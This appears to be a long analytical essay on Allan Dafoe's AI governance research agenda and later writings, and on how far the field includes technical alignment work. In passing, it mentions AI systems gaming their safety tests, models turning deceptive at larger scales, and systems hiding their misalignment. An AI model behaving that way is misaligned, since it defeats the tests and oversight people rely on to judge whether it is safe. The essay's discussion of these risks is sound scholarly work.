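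A field that chooses its problems by their stakes can include questions on almost any subject, even tax or submarines, but only if the stakes are high enough. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Dafoe said his programme worked on "every aspect" of the development, deployment, regulation and norms of AI that bore on the highest stakes. This is probably the best evidence for the wide reading outside the agenda itself, because alignment is an aspect of development and certainly bears on the highest stakes.

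That remark was unscripted, though, and he described the relationship better elsewhere in the conversation. He praised Alphabet, Google's parent company, for supporting Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks, work that Dafoe called highly technical and extremely important for safety. He brought it up because he wanted a norm that the companies profiting most from AI should set an example of good practice. Dafoe's contribution was to argue that companies should be expected to fund research like Olah's.

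In the agenda, Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites and especially to leaders. Even democracies could slide back.
- **War between great powers.** AI could give a big advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift the balance of power so quickly that a country attacks before it falls behind. Crises could also escalate faster than people can manage.
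- **Misaligned superhuman systems.** These could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks the risk is much greater if labs and countries are racing, because safety measures plausibly take time and resources.
- **Erosion of values by competition.** Even if humanity escapes the other three, everyone may have to keep choosing between what they care about and what keeps them competitive. A country that wants people to make its military decisions, for example, might have to give that up if its rivals let faster machines decide.

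Only one of the agenda's four risks is about alignment, and the other three could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. This explains the field's breadth better than any wish to absorb technical work. People who worried about advanced AI already had a field that studied misaligned systems. They had much less research on dictators, preventive wars and ruinous competition, so Dafoe's field had to extend well beyond alignment into politics.

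The agenda treats all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible. A company that rushes out a dangerous system gets the profit, while the whole world shares the danger. Dafoe adds that these harms could be extreme and hard to predict, and that they cross borders and generations. Markets and individual governments handle such harms badly. Misalignment is therefore a governance problem in the sense that someone has to give developers a reason to care about it, but this doesn't make the technical solution a matter for political scientists.

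### Not knowing which questions mattered

Dafoe, the programme's director, described the field as "in its infancy" in his annual report for 2018 and doubted that anyone could yet identify the crucial questions. The agenda gives two historical warnings. It took about ten years after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin for a major funder to see convincing proof that it was worth serious investment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they flew. If inventors can misjudge their own inventions this badly, a small group in Oxford could easily misjudge which AI capability would matter most.

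Dafoe declined to rank the questions for the field. He offered tests that individuals could apply, such as whether a question is important, tractable and neglected, and whether they have some advantage in answering it. His simplest advice was to pick whichever questions "most grab you" and start "furiously working".

He did have opinions. On the podcast he called the AI race the most important issue to work on over the coming decades, and in the interview with Wiblin and Harris he said that some problems plainly matter more than others. But he doubted that anybody had found the core problems in a form precise and self-contained enough for people to concentrate on them. He and his colleague Carrick Flynn called the work of finding them "disentangling". He thought this work was probably the highest priority, but hard to do with many people at once.

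He also wanted a wide range of expertise. The projects he suggested in that interview include case studies of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and of the International Space Station, economic models of races, forecasting, moral philosophy, constitutional design and surveys of public opinion. He concluded that "we basically need a social science of the AI revolution" because AI would touch everything and political processes are so interdependent. On the University of Oxford's website, he called a range of disciplines "necessary and critical" to meeting the challenges of AI.

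The phrase "social science" shows that the field was meant to be broad in social research. A social scientist, a historian or a philosopher could do everything he gives as an example, although forecasting would need help from people who know AI. He told Wiblin that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the project important, but that it posed a methodological challenge for some branches of the discipline, because researchers can't easily run experiments on the future. When he presented the work at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it. His answer in the interview was that researchers should search where they think they dropped their keys, and not just where the lamp shines. That is an argument for loosening the methods of social science, and it has little to do with computer science.

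Wiblin asked Dafoe whether AI policy had a canonical paper like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had introduced many people to the technical field. Dafoe replied that there wasn't a single one yet, and that his group was working on a paper sketching the research landscape. He evidently thought of the agenda as a companion to the safety paper.

On one of the workshop slides, Dafoe suggested that AI researchers could contribute to AI governance by helping study the technical landscape, improving public understanding of AI, building an international network for science diplomacy, considering the social impact of their work, and focusing on technical problems especially relevant to social ones. The last suggestion might cover some alignment research. But he was addressing machine-learning researchers, the audience best able to work on alignment, and he didn't ask them to do it as a contribution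 to governance.

### Enough time to test

In Boston, Dafoe offered a conjecture that tied alignment to politics more closely than anything else in his early talks. Alignment might not be very hard if developers have enough time to test the finished system thoroughly before releasing it, as companies do with new drugs, but it might be almost impossible if they don't. He thought this was plausible, and said it should direct attention to the world around the system and to whether developers have the time and incentives to run the tests.

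Someone could take this as proof that alignment is part of governance. If testing works given enough time, and politics determines how much time there is, then politics determines whether systems end up aligned.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers have a 30% chance of getting the time they need, a 90% chance of succeeding if they get it, and no chance otherwise. Their overall chance of success is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points through better institutions would bring the total to 36%, while raising the second by the same amount through better testing methods would bring it to only 30%. Anyone who believes the conjecture should therefore put extra effort into institutions.

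But if developers would succeed only 20% of the time even with a long delay, the starting chance is 6%. Ten more percentage points for institutions would raise it to 8%, and ten more for methods instead would raise it to 9%. The conjecture helps decide where to spend the next pound, but it doesn't change the kind of work the money pays for, because somebody still has to design the tests, run them and fix any faults that turn up.

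Dafoe's own comparison with drugs shows this. Drug trials depend on laws that stop companies from selling a medicine before they finish testing it, and without those laws some companies would certainly skip the trials. But this dependence doesn't make pharmacology a branch of law, and developing a better heart drug still takes chemists.

The conjecture is also less certain than the comparison suggests, because it assumes that safety work can wait until the end. On his workshop slides, Dafoe asks whether developers can do this work alongside the rest, only at the end, as with testing, or only at the start, because safety depends on the system's basic design. If the design matters most, two extra years at the end might only confirm that the system is unsafe. The agenda also includes the warning that a clever system may game its tests, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a pill.

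He seems to have become more careful about the claim that two years would be enough. In Boston he presented it as a plausible conjecture. On the slides it is one of several opinions on how hard safety is, alongside the opinions that safety isn't very hard and that it is nearly impossible. The agenda uses it in describing the most pessimistic of the medium-difficulty views. The difference may reflect a change of mind, or only the greater length of the later documents.

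Dafoe narrowed the conjecture further in the questions after the Boston talk. The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that two years sounded optimistic when people have argued about the good life for thousands of years. Dafoe answered that the conjecture was about a single person who knows what they want and is trying to build a machine that advances those interests. How to combine the preferences of many people was a political question, what people ought to want was a deeper one, and he needed philosophers and political thinkers for both. Even here, where he comes closest to making alignment depend on politics, he keeps the engineering problem separate from the other two.

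### Institutions without a method

The claim that the right institutions are close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with the four risks goes further than the testing conjecture, and it is much more convincing for some of the risks than for others. The first column below follows the agenda, and the rest is interpretation.

| Source of catastrophe | What institutions could do | What engineers would have to add |
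|---|---|---|
| Totalitarianism | Limit leaders' powers and protect elections and courts | Perhaps surveillance tools that protect privacy |
| Great-power war | Negotiate agreements and check compliance | Tools for verification |
| Misaligned systems | Fund research, slow developers down or forbid development | A method of alignment, unless the ban is permanent |
| Erosion of values | Restrain competition | Probably very little |

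The claim is almost true by definition for totalitarianism and the erosion of values, since these are failures of institutions. The same is true of war, to a lesser extent. Misalignment is different, because a perfectly run world could still be unable to build a safe superintelligence.

If researchers could still find an alignment method, institutions are enough only alongside alignment research, because a ten-year delay without that research just postpones the danger by ten years.

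If no alignment method is possible, only a permanent ban would be enough, and governance could replace alignment research. In the agenda, Dafoe considers central control over AI development and the power to shut projects down, so he clearly had something like a ban in mind. But when an audience member in Boston asked why humanity shouldn't simply leave AI alone, Dafoe replied that stopping progress was "politically infeasible" and that people would lose benefits such as possible cures for Alzheimer's disease.

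The two positions can both be true. Shutting down a few dangerous projects is a smaller step than halting AI everywhere, and the agenda's claim is about what the right institutions could do if they existed, not how likely they are to exist. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks and bound one company, so they are weak evidence on whether a lasting worldwide ban would be possible. Still, if alignment is impossible, sufficient institutions would be ones that Dafoe himself had doubted anyone could build. The phrase "the right institutions" hides this difficulty, because "right" can cover whatever would be needed.

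The appeal to necessity has its own problem. Dafoe writes that without the right institutions, perhaps only a technical miracle would be enough. A cheap and reliable method of alignment is an obvious candidate, but it wouldn't stop a dictator from using aligned machines. The miracle would have to be a system so capable and well-intentioned that it helped with the other three risks too. Dafoe had suggested something like that in Boston, where he said that building AI well could greatly reduce other existential risks. If so, technical work could in principle replace institutions, just as a permanent ban could replace technical work. Each is a partial substitute for the other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one contains the other.

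### Does the breadth dilute effort?

In 2018 Dafoe's group had about a dozen people. The agenda covered surveillance, unemployment, tax competition, nuclear stability, autonomous weapons, trade policy and the constitution of a world government. Anyone worried about human extinction could reasonably object that this was far too much for a dozen people, who should focus on the two or three worst dangers.

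When Dafoe defined transformative AI, he admitted that a wider concept risked "diluting our efforts". He accepted the risk for the sake of the wider conversation and to include developments that seem small but later turn out to be enormous. These reasons defend one term, not the whole field, but they apply fairly well to the field too, since a group that studies only superintelligence could miss an ordinary surveillance system that makes a dictatorship permanent.

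Dafoe also told Wiblin and Harris that he would rather match people's advantages to the range of problems than push the whole community into one narrow problem. Most researchers can't move freely between subjects. A historian of arms control who switches to machine learning, for example, will probably be a poor engineer for years. If Dafoe was right about how little anyone knew, spreading people out was also a sensible way to avoid having everyone work on the wrong question.

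This approach works better for volunteers than for directors and funders. Someone with money for three salaries can't hire people with every comparative advantage, and has to decide whether the third person studies taxes or missiles. The agenda gives that reader very little help, and "start with what grabs you" is bad advice for a foundation. Dafoe could have published his own order of priorities with a warning that he might be wrong. He had at least a top priority, since he thought the race mattered most.

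The dilution objection is also a reason to doubt that he meant to include alignment. Adding a whole branch of computer science would have made the dilution far worse, and alignment needed the help least. In Boston he had said that AI strategy was where AI safety had been two years earlier. By then the leading AI groups had safety teams, students were writing doctorates with safety in mind, and the technical work was making progress. He told Wiblin that the political side had lagged because AI researchers were closest to the technology and saw the danger first, while social scientists and policymakers were further away. The agenda was an attempt to recruit the social scientists and policymakers who hadn't yet noticed the danger.

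## How the Oxford programme and later authors used the definition

Dafoe's programme kept publishing after August 2018, and he kept explaining the field, so readers can compare the definition with the work done under the name "AI governance". The earliest evidence is the most useful for working out what he meant, because he wrote the programme's 2018 annual report while he had the same job and colleagues as when he wrote the agenda. His remarks from 2020 or 2025 may reflect a change of mind, a new employer, or changes in the field. Other writers' use of the definition shows only how they understood it, and those who copied the one-line version may not have read the footnote on page 25.

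### What the programme published in 2018

Dafoe describes ten pieces of research in the annual report. Sorting them by the agenda's clusters takes some judgement, but he assigned four of them to clusters himself when he presented the programme's work at a conference in January 2019.

| Work | Cluster | Who placed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda | All three | Follows from its contents |
| Survey asking AI researchers when AI will outperform people | Technical landscape | Dafoe |
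| Formal study of how the balance between attack and defence shifts as investment grows | Technical landscape | Judgement |
| Report on malicious uses of AI | AI politics | Dafoe |
| Bostrom's paper on inventions that would devastate civilisation by default | AI politics | Dafoe |
| Report on China's AI strategy | AI politics | Judgement |
| Syllabus on AI and international security | AI politics | Judgement |
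| Paper on policy aims for superintelligent AI | AI ideal governance | Dafoe |
| Chapter arguing for conditional optimism about AI | AI ideal governance | Judgement |
| Typology of humanity's vulnerabilities to existential risk | None, because it covers far more than AI | Judgement |

Of the ten works, four belong to AI politics, two to the technical landscape and two to ideal governance. The agenda belongs to all three clusters, and one paper falls outside them. None of the ten is technical alignment research. Someone else might move the study of attack and defence to AI politics, or Bostrom's paper to ideal governance, since it concerns what kind of world order could survive a terrible invention, but neither change would add any alignment research.

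Dafoe wrote that the programme had produced more than ten outputs and presented these ten as some of the biggest, so he may have left out a small technical paper. But he was generous about what he included, listing a manuscript by Bostrom, who ran the whole institute, and papers written with people at the University of Copenhagen and at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The institute also had alignment researchers, such as Armstrong. If Dafoe had thought of alignment as a kind of governance, he could easily have listed their papers to make a young programme look more productive.

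But annual reports tend to follow the organisation chart. A history department's report would leave out a book on Rome by a colleague in classics, even though the book is history. So the list is better evidence of who did which work in Oxford than of what Dafoe thought the word covered.

Some members of the programme worked on safety from the social side, which is roughly the relationship to safety that the agenda recommends. Matthijs Maas presented a paper on "normal accidents" in AI, a term from a sociological theory that complicated, tightly connected systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. Other members joined a working group on safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and charities together.

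Two years later the programme was larger, but the pattern had changed little. For 2020, GovAI reported a core team of nine, 21 affiliates and collaborators, and 15 academic publications. The ten topics it named include antitrust, intellectual property, China and the history of economic growth. "Trustworthy AI development" and "cooperative AI" come closest to engineering, but neither term means alignment.

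### A fourth part, and a puzzling list

Dafoe gave the conference talk on 5 January 2019 at Beneficial AGI 2019, a little over four months after he published the agenda. His slides keep the three clusters and add "policy", which he thought they had left out. He describes policy as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to share profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity.

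Dafoe's talk kept safety in the same place, as the last of seven topics under the technical landscape, after forecasting and the measurement of progress. He illustrated that part of the talk with his group's research on the political effects of cryptography, the strategic properties of AI, and the opinions of AI researchers, but he had no safety project to present.

The slides also contain the most awkward evidence for anyone who thinks Dafoe always kept the fields apart. Under "Political Challenges from (Near-Term) AI", he has a column called "Politics of Algorithms" with nine entries:

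- privacy
- fairness
- transparency, together with interpretability and auditability
- accountability
- robustness
- safety
- security
- alignment
- innovation

Alignment is named among the political challenges, which it never is in the agenda's chapter headings. A supporter of the wide reading could say that Dafoe had now put it in the politics cluster.

The heading makes a more modest explanation more likely, that the slide lists things people fight over politically when algorithms enter public life. Innovation is also on the list, and political arguments about innovation policy don't make inventing a part of political science. Alignment has a political side too, because people disagree about whose wishes a system should follow and how much a company must spend on getting it right. On a later copy of the slide, Dafoe notes that competition, especially between great powers, makes many of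 these problems worse, and he made the same point about safety in the agenda. Still, he may have explained the entry differently in the talk itself.

He also lists "highly technical" among eight properties that make AI hard to govern, along with diffuse harms and unclear responsibility. There he treats the engineering as an obstacle to governance.

### Safety as a neighbouring field

Dafoe's September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* opens with the agenda's definition and credits the agenda in a footnote, but drops the list of five dimensions that followed it. Dafoe instead adds that the field relates to how people make decisions about AI, and to the institutions that would help them decide well. Without the five dimensions, the definition is even broader than the 2018 version. The added sentence narrows it again, and more clearly than the list did, because a training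 method isn't a way of making decisions.

A few paragraphs later, Dafoe describes a "superintelligence perspective", whose adherents worry mainly about a machine far more intelligent than people, and says it shows why AI must be safe and aligned with human values. He writes that the field of AI safety exists partly to meet this challenge. He then assigns to governance the problems of managing competition between developers and of "constitution design", or deciding who controls a superintelligence and how its owner shares the benefits.

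He thinks work on these problems can partly replace work on safety, and vice versa. Each can also help the other. For example, if engineers find a way to verify what an AI system does, governments can sign an agreement they wouldn't otherwise have trusted. He concludes that it is imperative "that these fields be in conversation with each other", which suggests that he sees them as separate fields rather than one as a branch of the other.

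In a footnote to the essay, Dafoe contrasts two views of what research is for. On the "product model", the value is in the written answer, as with research that yields a usable vaccine. On the "field building" model, most of the value comes from the expertise, credibility and contacts that people gain while doing the research. He estimates that the written product accounts for about 20% of the value of AI governance research. For AI safety research, he estimates a larger share, but still less than half.

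Dafoe presents the numbers as guesses. They rest on his prediction that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others see that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargains over Eastern Europe, espionage, public opinion and the personalities of a few officials, none of which Wells could have planned for. So governance researchers mostly prepare themselves to give good advice when it is needed. Dafoe doesn't explain why safety is different, but a method that makes models behave better is probably more like the vaccine, since other engineers can use it without having met the inventor.

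That difference suggests that Dafoe had practical reasons for keeping the two kinds of work apart. A funder who judged both by their papers would undervalue governance work.

Other parts of the essay bring technical work and governance closer together. When Dafoe lists what research can provide to important decision-makers, "technical solutions" comes first. He wants the community worried about long-term AI risk to be a "Metropolis" with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island. He also argues that people who expect harm to come through many ordinary channels, such as weaker nuclear deterrence or rising inequality, need to understand safety and governance "in a broad way". His analogy is that policies against smoking can do more about cancer than investment in chemotherapy. Such close cooperation could easily blur the line between safety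 and governance, but Dafoe still names them separately.

### Alignment as an old political problem

Of everything Dafoe wrote after 2018, his chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* best supports the wide reading. In the abstract, he defines AI governance as the norms and institutions that influence the development and use of AI, plus policy work and "research efforts to make it go well". Read literally, those efforts include research on alignment.

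He also gives alignment a more prominent place than it had in the agenda. One of his four clusters of risk is now "the problems of control, alignment, and political order". He defines the control problem as whether human intentions control what an advanced AI does, and he treats alignment as one aspect of that problem.

He then suggests that readers who find runaway machines implausible should think about corporations, armies and political parties. Societies have always struggled to control these powerful bodies, using a patchwork of methods that sometimes fails. President Kennedy had trouble with his Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and officers in some countries overthrow the government they are supposed to serve.

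Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder, who knows more about the job and has interests of his own. The homeowner can ask for a second opinion, hold back the last payment or read reviews. Dafoe points out that an AI agent may also be far more intelligent than the principal, who then may not know which questions to ask or may lack the concepts to understand the answers. A second opinion helps much less if the principal can't understand it either.

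He thinks governance scholars can contribute here because they have long studied oversight, transparency, whistleblowers and representation. He says AI researchers were doing almost all the work on alignment and control at the time, and that this work "would benefit from experts in social science and governance".

The sentence reads more naturally as an invitation to help with another field's problem, though it could also mean that alignment belongs to governance and governance scholars had neglected it. Dafoe's discussion of the two fields elsewhere in the chapter supports the first reading. He describes how researchers in "AGI safety" began with thought experiments about superintelligence and then built experimental programmes on existing systems. He calls this an "analogous movement" and recommends that AI governance do something similar by working on present problems in ways that will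 also help with extreme ones. The comparison only makes sense if AGI safety and AI governance are different fields.

The chapter does show that he had come to see the border as less clear. In 2018 he used corporate scandals to explain why controlling AI is hard. In the chapter he says the two control problems are "likely to intertwine", because companies and armies will themselves be using AI. If an army refuses an order partly because of advice from its AI systems, it won't be obvious whether the problem is technical or constitutional.

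### At Google DeepMind

In 2025, 80,000 Hours published another interview with Dafoe, who by then directed "frontier safety and governance" at Google DeepMind. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini. His description of his team suggests that the two fields are not merged there, although his job title looks like a merger.

The team works on frontier safety, frontier governance and frontier planning. The frontier safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities, forecast when such capabilities will arrive, and plan how to respond. Their work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's approach to managing extreme risks. Frontier governance involves advising on norms, policies, regulations and institutions, and frontier planning involves trying to foresee new problems on the way to artificial general intelligence. Dafoe says that his team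 works with partner teams on AI safety, Gemini safety and alignment. So in 2025 the agenda's author ran a group with "safety" in its name, while other people in the company worked on alignment.

In 2018 Dafoe used "safety" for the technical field that builds safe systems. At Google DeepMind he also used it for measuring what a finished system can do and deciding how to handle the risk. That work takes engineering skill but is mostly useful to the people who decide about release. Safety overlapped more with governance because it came to include more decision-making, while alignment kept its own team. This is one company's structure, and companies often rename teams, so it is weak evidence about what Dafoe thought at Oxford.

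He makes a more substantial argument about alignment in the same interview. He says that "alignment is insufficient for good outcomes", and then that solving it isn't even necessary. He asks listeners to imagine that researchers solve 90% of the problem, so models do what people want within certain bounds but can't be trusted beyond them. If humanity can coordinate, it can use AI only where it is safe, and the unsolved 10% never causes a disaster. He calls global coordination almost a necessary and sufficient condition. In the opposite case, researchers solve alignment completely but great powers can't coordinate, and each builds obedient AI to use against the others.

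Like his claim about institutions in the agenda, this makes the outcome depend almost entirely on politics. But his example assumes, without discussion, that people know where the safe bounds are. If a model seems trustworthy at every size anyone has tested and becomes deceptive at the next one, even a perfectly coordinated world could exceed those bounds. Finding them is technical work, and some of it is alignment research. A more cautious world could stop far short of the likely bounds, but it would give up some of the benefits of AI. Coordination is therefore sufficient only if people can measure how far to trust a system, or are willing to stop very early.

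He also explains which alignment research he thinks is worth paying for. Companies already want well-behaved assistants because badly behaved ones are bad products. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences. Researchers motivated by safety developed the method, but he suggests that companies might have developed it a couple of years later without them. So people who want to improve the odds should look for alignment work that the market won't do in time, such as work on systems that hide their misalignment. He considers investment in alignment a very good bet overall. Deciding which part of it needs outside money is a question about incentives, and therefore a governance question in the agenda's sense, but someone who can do the research still has to act on the answer.

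Dafoe spent much of the interview on cooperative AI, a research programme that he and several coauthors had proposed in 2020. It aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with each other and with people, and at helping people cooperate. In one of his examples, a seller would accept £80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100. Each hides their limit to get a better price, so they sometimes fail to reach a deal that would have suited both. If each sent an AI delegate into a sealed environment that could release only a final price or "no deal", the delegates could compare limits honestly and come back with £90, without either person learning the other's limit.

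Building such delegates is machine learning work, but it addresses the failures of cooperation discussed in the agenda's chapters on politics rather than making any one system safer in the ordinary sense. Dafoe describes it as a second piece of the puzzle alongside safe systems, so even he now had a technical project that didn't fit well into either of the old categories.

### How other writers sorted the work

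The forum reader who admired the agenda's scale of difficulty also guessed that the section on avoiding arms races best indicated what Dafoe would work on next. Dafoe's later work fit this guess. By January 2019 he and Waqar Zaidi were studying past attempts at international control of powerful technologies, and in 2020 he called the international control of AI one of the most important problems in the field.

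Maas, who had been with the Oxford programme in 2018, later mapped the field that the agenda had introduced. In an early post, *Components of strategic clarity*, he dates developments in long-term AI governance from "the appearance of Allan Dafoe's research agenda". The post's long table of the field's work lists "technical alignment approaches" under the technical parameters of the problem, next to timelines and possible forms of advanced AI. Maas also collects explanations of how research might lead to a good outcome and divides them by field. He puts writers such as Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger under technical AI alignment, and Dafoe, Jade Leung and Ben Garfinkel, all from the Oxford programme, under long-term AI governance.

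Maas kept this arrangement in the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, a much longer literature review. One section, titled "Profile of technical alignment problem", covers work on where alignment researchers are, how their approaches compare, and whether AI companies would solve the safety problems by default. Maas collects overviews of alignment there and leaves the methods to other reviews. He therefore treats alignment much as Dafoe did in the technical landscape cluster, as a fact about the world that governance researchers need to understand.

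He says he doesn't want to engage in "restrictive boundary policing", and he counts any research that helps answer part of the governance puzzle. An alignment method that took few resources to apply would surely qualify, because nothing would change the puzzle more. His test therefore allowed him to include alignment research, but he mainly included research about it, so his review is fairly good evidence of what people in the field expected to find under the heading. He also admits that he probably captured 70% of the relevant work at best.

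The wording of his definition changed between the post and the review. In the post, the field's purpose is to "positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future". The review uses Dafoe's phrase about navigating the transition again, but to state the field's purpose.

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas quotes with approval Dafoe's call for a field that is "inclusive to heterogenous motivations and perspectives". Dafoe was asking scholars of AI ethics and people worried about extinction to stop treating each other as rivals, not calling for the field to include alignment. He expected the missing pieces of any puzzle to turn up across "many disciplinary domains and policy areas".

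### Technical work that belongs to governance

People sometimes informally define AI governance as all non-technical work on AI risk. This definition is easy to remember and close to the division in the agenda's footnote, but it excludes the engineers who build tools for inspectors and regulators.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues named and catalogued that work in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). They define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". For example, engineers who follow progress in AI video can warn governments that convincing fakes are coming. More accurate technical information can help officials choose between regulatory tools, such as registration and disclosure. A reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings would let outside auditors enforce a safety rule that would otherwise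 depend on trust.

The catalogue has six "capacities", which the authors apply to data, computing power, models and deployed systems:

| Capacity | What it allows people to do | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate systems and their effects on society | Making tests of a model reliable |
| Access | Study models and data from outside the company | Sharing datasets without exposing private information |
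| Verification | Check what developers claim | Confirming where a chip is or what it is computing |
| Security | Protect systems from theft and tampering | Building hardware that resists tampering |
| Operationalisation | Turn principles and laws into technical requirements | Translating a governance goal into a standard |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Keep track of how AI is developing | Predicting future advances and their effects |

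Two of the three projects discussed earlier fit here. The study of testing time is a kind of assessment, and the tool for outside inspection is verification. Preference training still doesn't fit. Reuel and colleagues write that their subject differs from AI safety and alignment because it "is not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". They exclude technical work that directly improves safety, though they call it "highly relevant to AI governance". Dafoe had used almost the same phrase in his footnote to describe the aspects of AI safety that his agenda summarised.

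The rule depends on the purpose of the work, which makes it hard to apply. One of the open problems is how to build models that resist modification, so that a person who downloads one can't easily retrain it to help with crimes. Such a model is safer, but it could also let a government allow companies to publish models that it would otherwise have to ban. Reuel and colleagues say in a footnote that they include measures that directly improve safety only when the measures support governance. Two engineers could therefore write the same code, one to protect customers and the other to make a regulation workable, and only the second would be doing technical AI governance. Any border based on purpose will have this problem, and Dafoe avoided it in 2018 by dividing the work according to whether it was technical.

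Dafoe's footnote allowed people to count everything except technical work as governance. Reuel and colleagues' 2024 paper moves some technical work into governance but leaves alignment outside it.

They also say that earlier overviews such as Dafoe's agenda "focus primarily on socio-political governance challenges", including job losses, inequality, shifts in national power and AI races, and that this literature helps explain why technical solutions are needed. This slightly understates the agenda's scope, since Dafoe had also asked for technical research on verification, but "primarily" is fair.

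Some of the people behind this description knew the agenda's origins well. Markus Anderljung joined the Oxford programme as a project manager in 2018, and Garfinkel wrote the study of attack and defence with Dafoe that year. Five of the 33 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation, and Bucknall had been there while he worked on the paper. However, according to a note on the paper, the authors don't all endorse everything in it, so Garfinkel and Anderljung may never have considered that sentence. The authors also had a reason to emphasise the political side of earlier work, because they wanted to show that a technical catalogue was missing.
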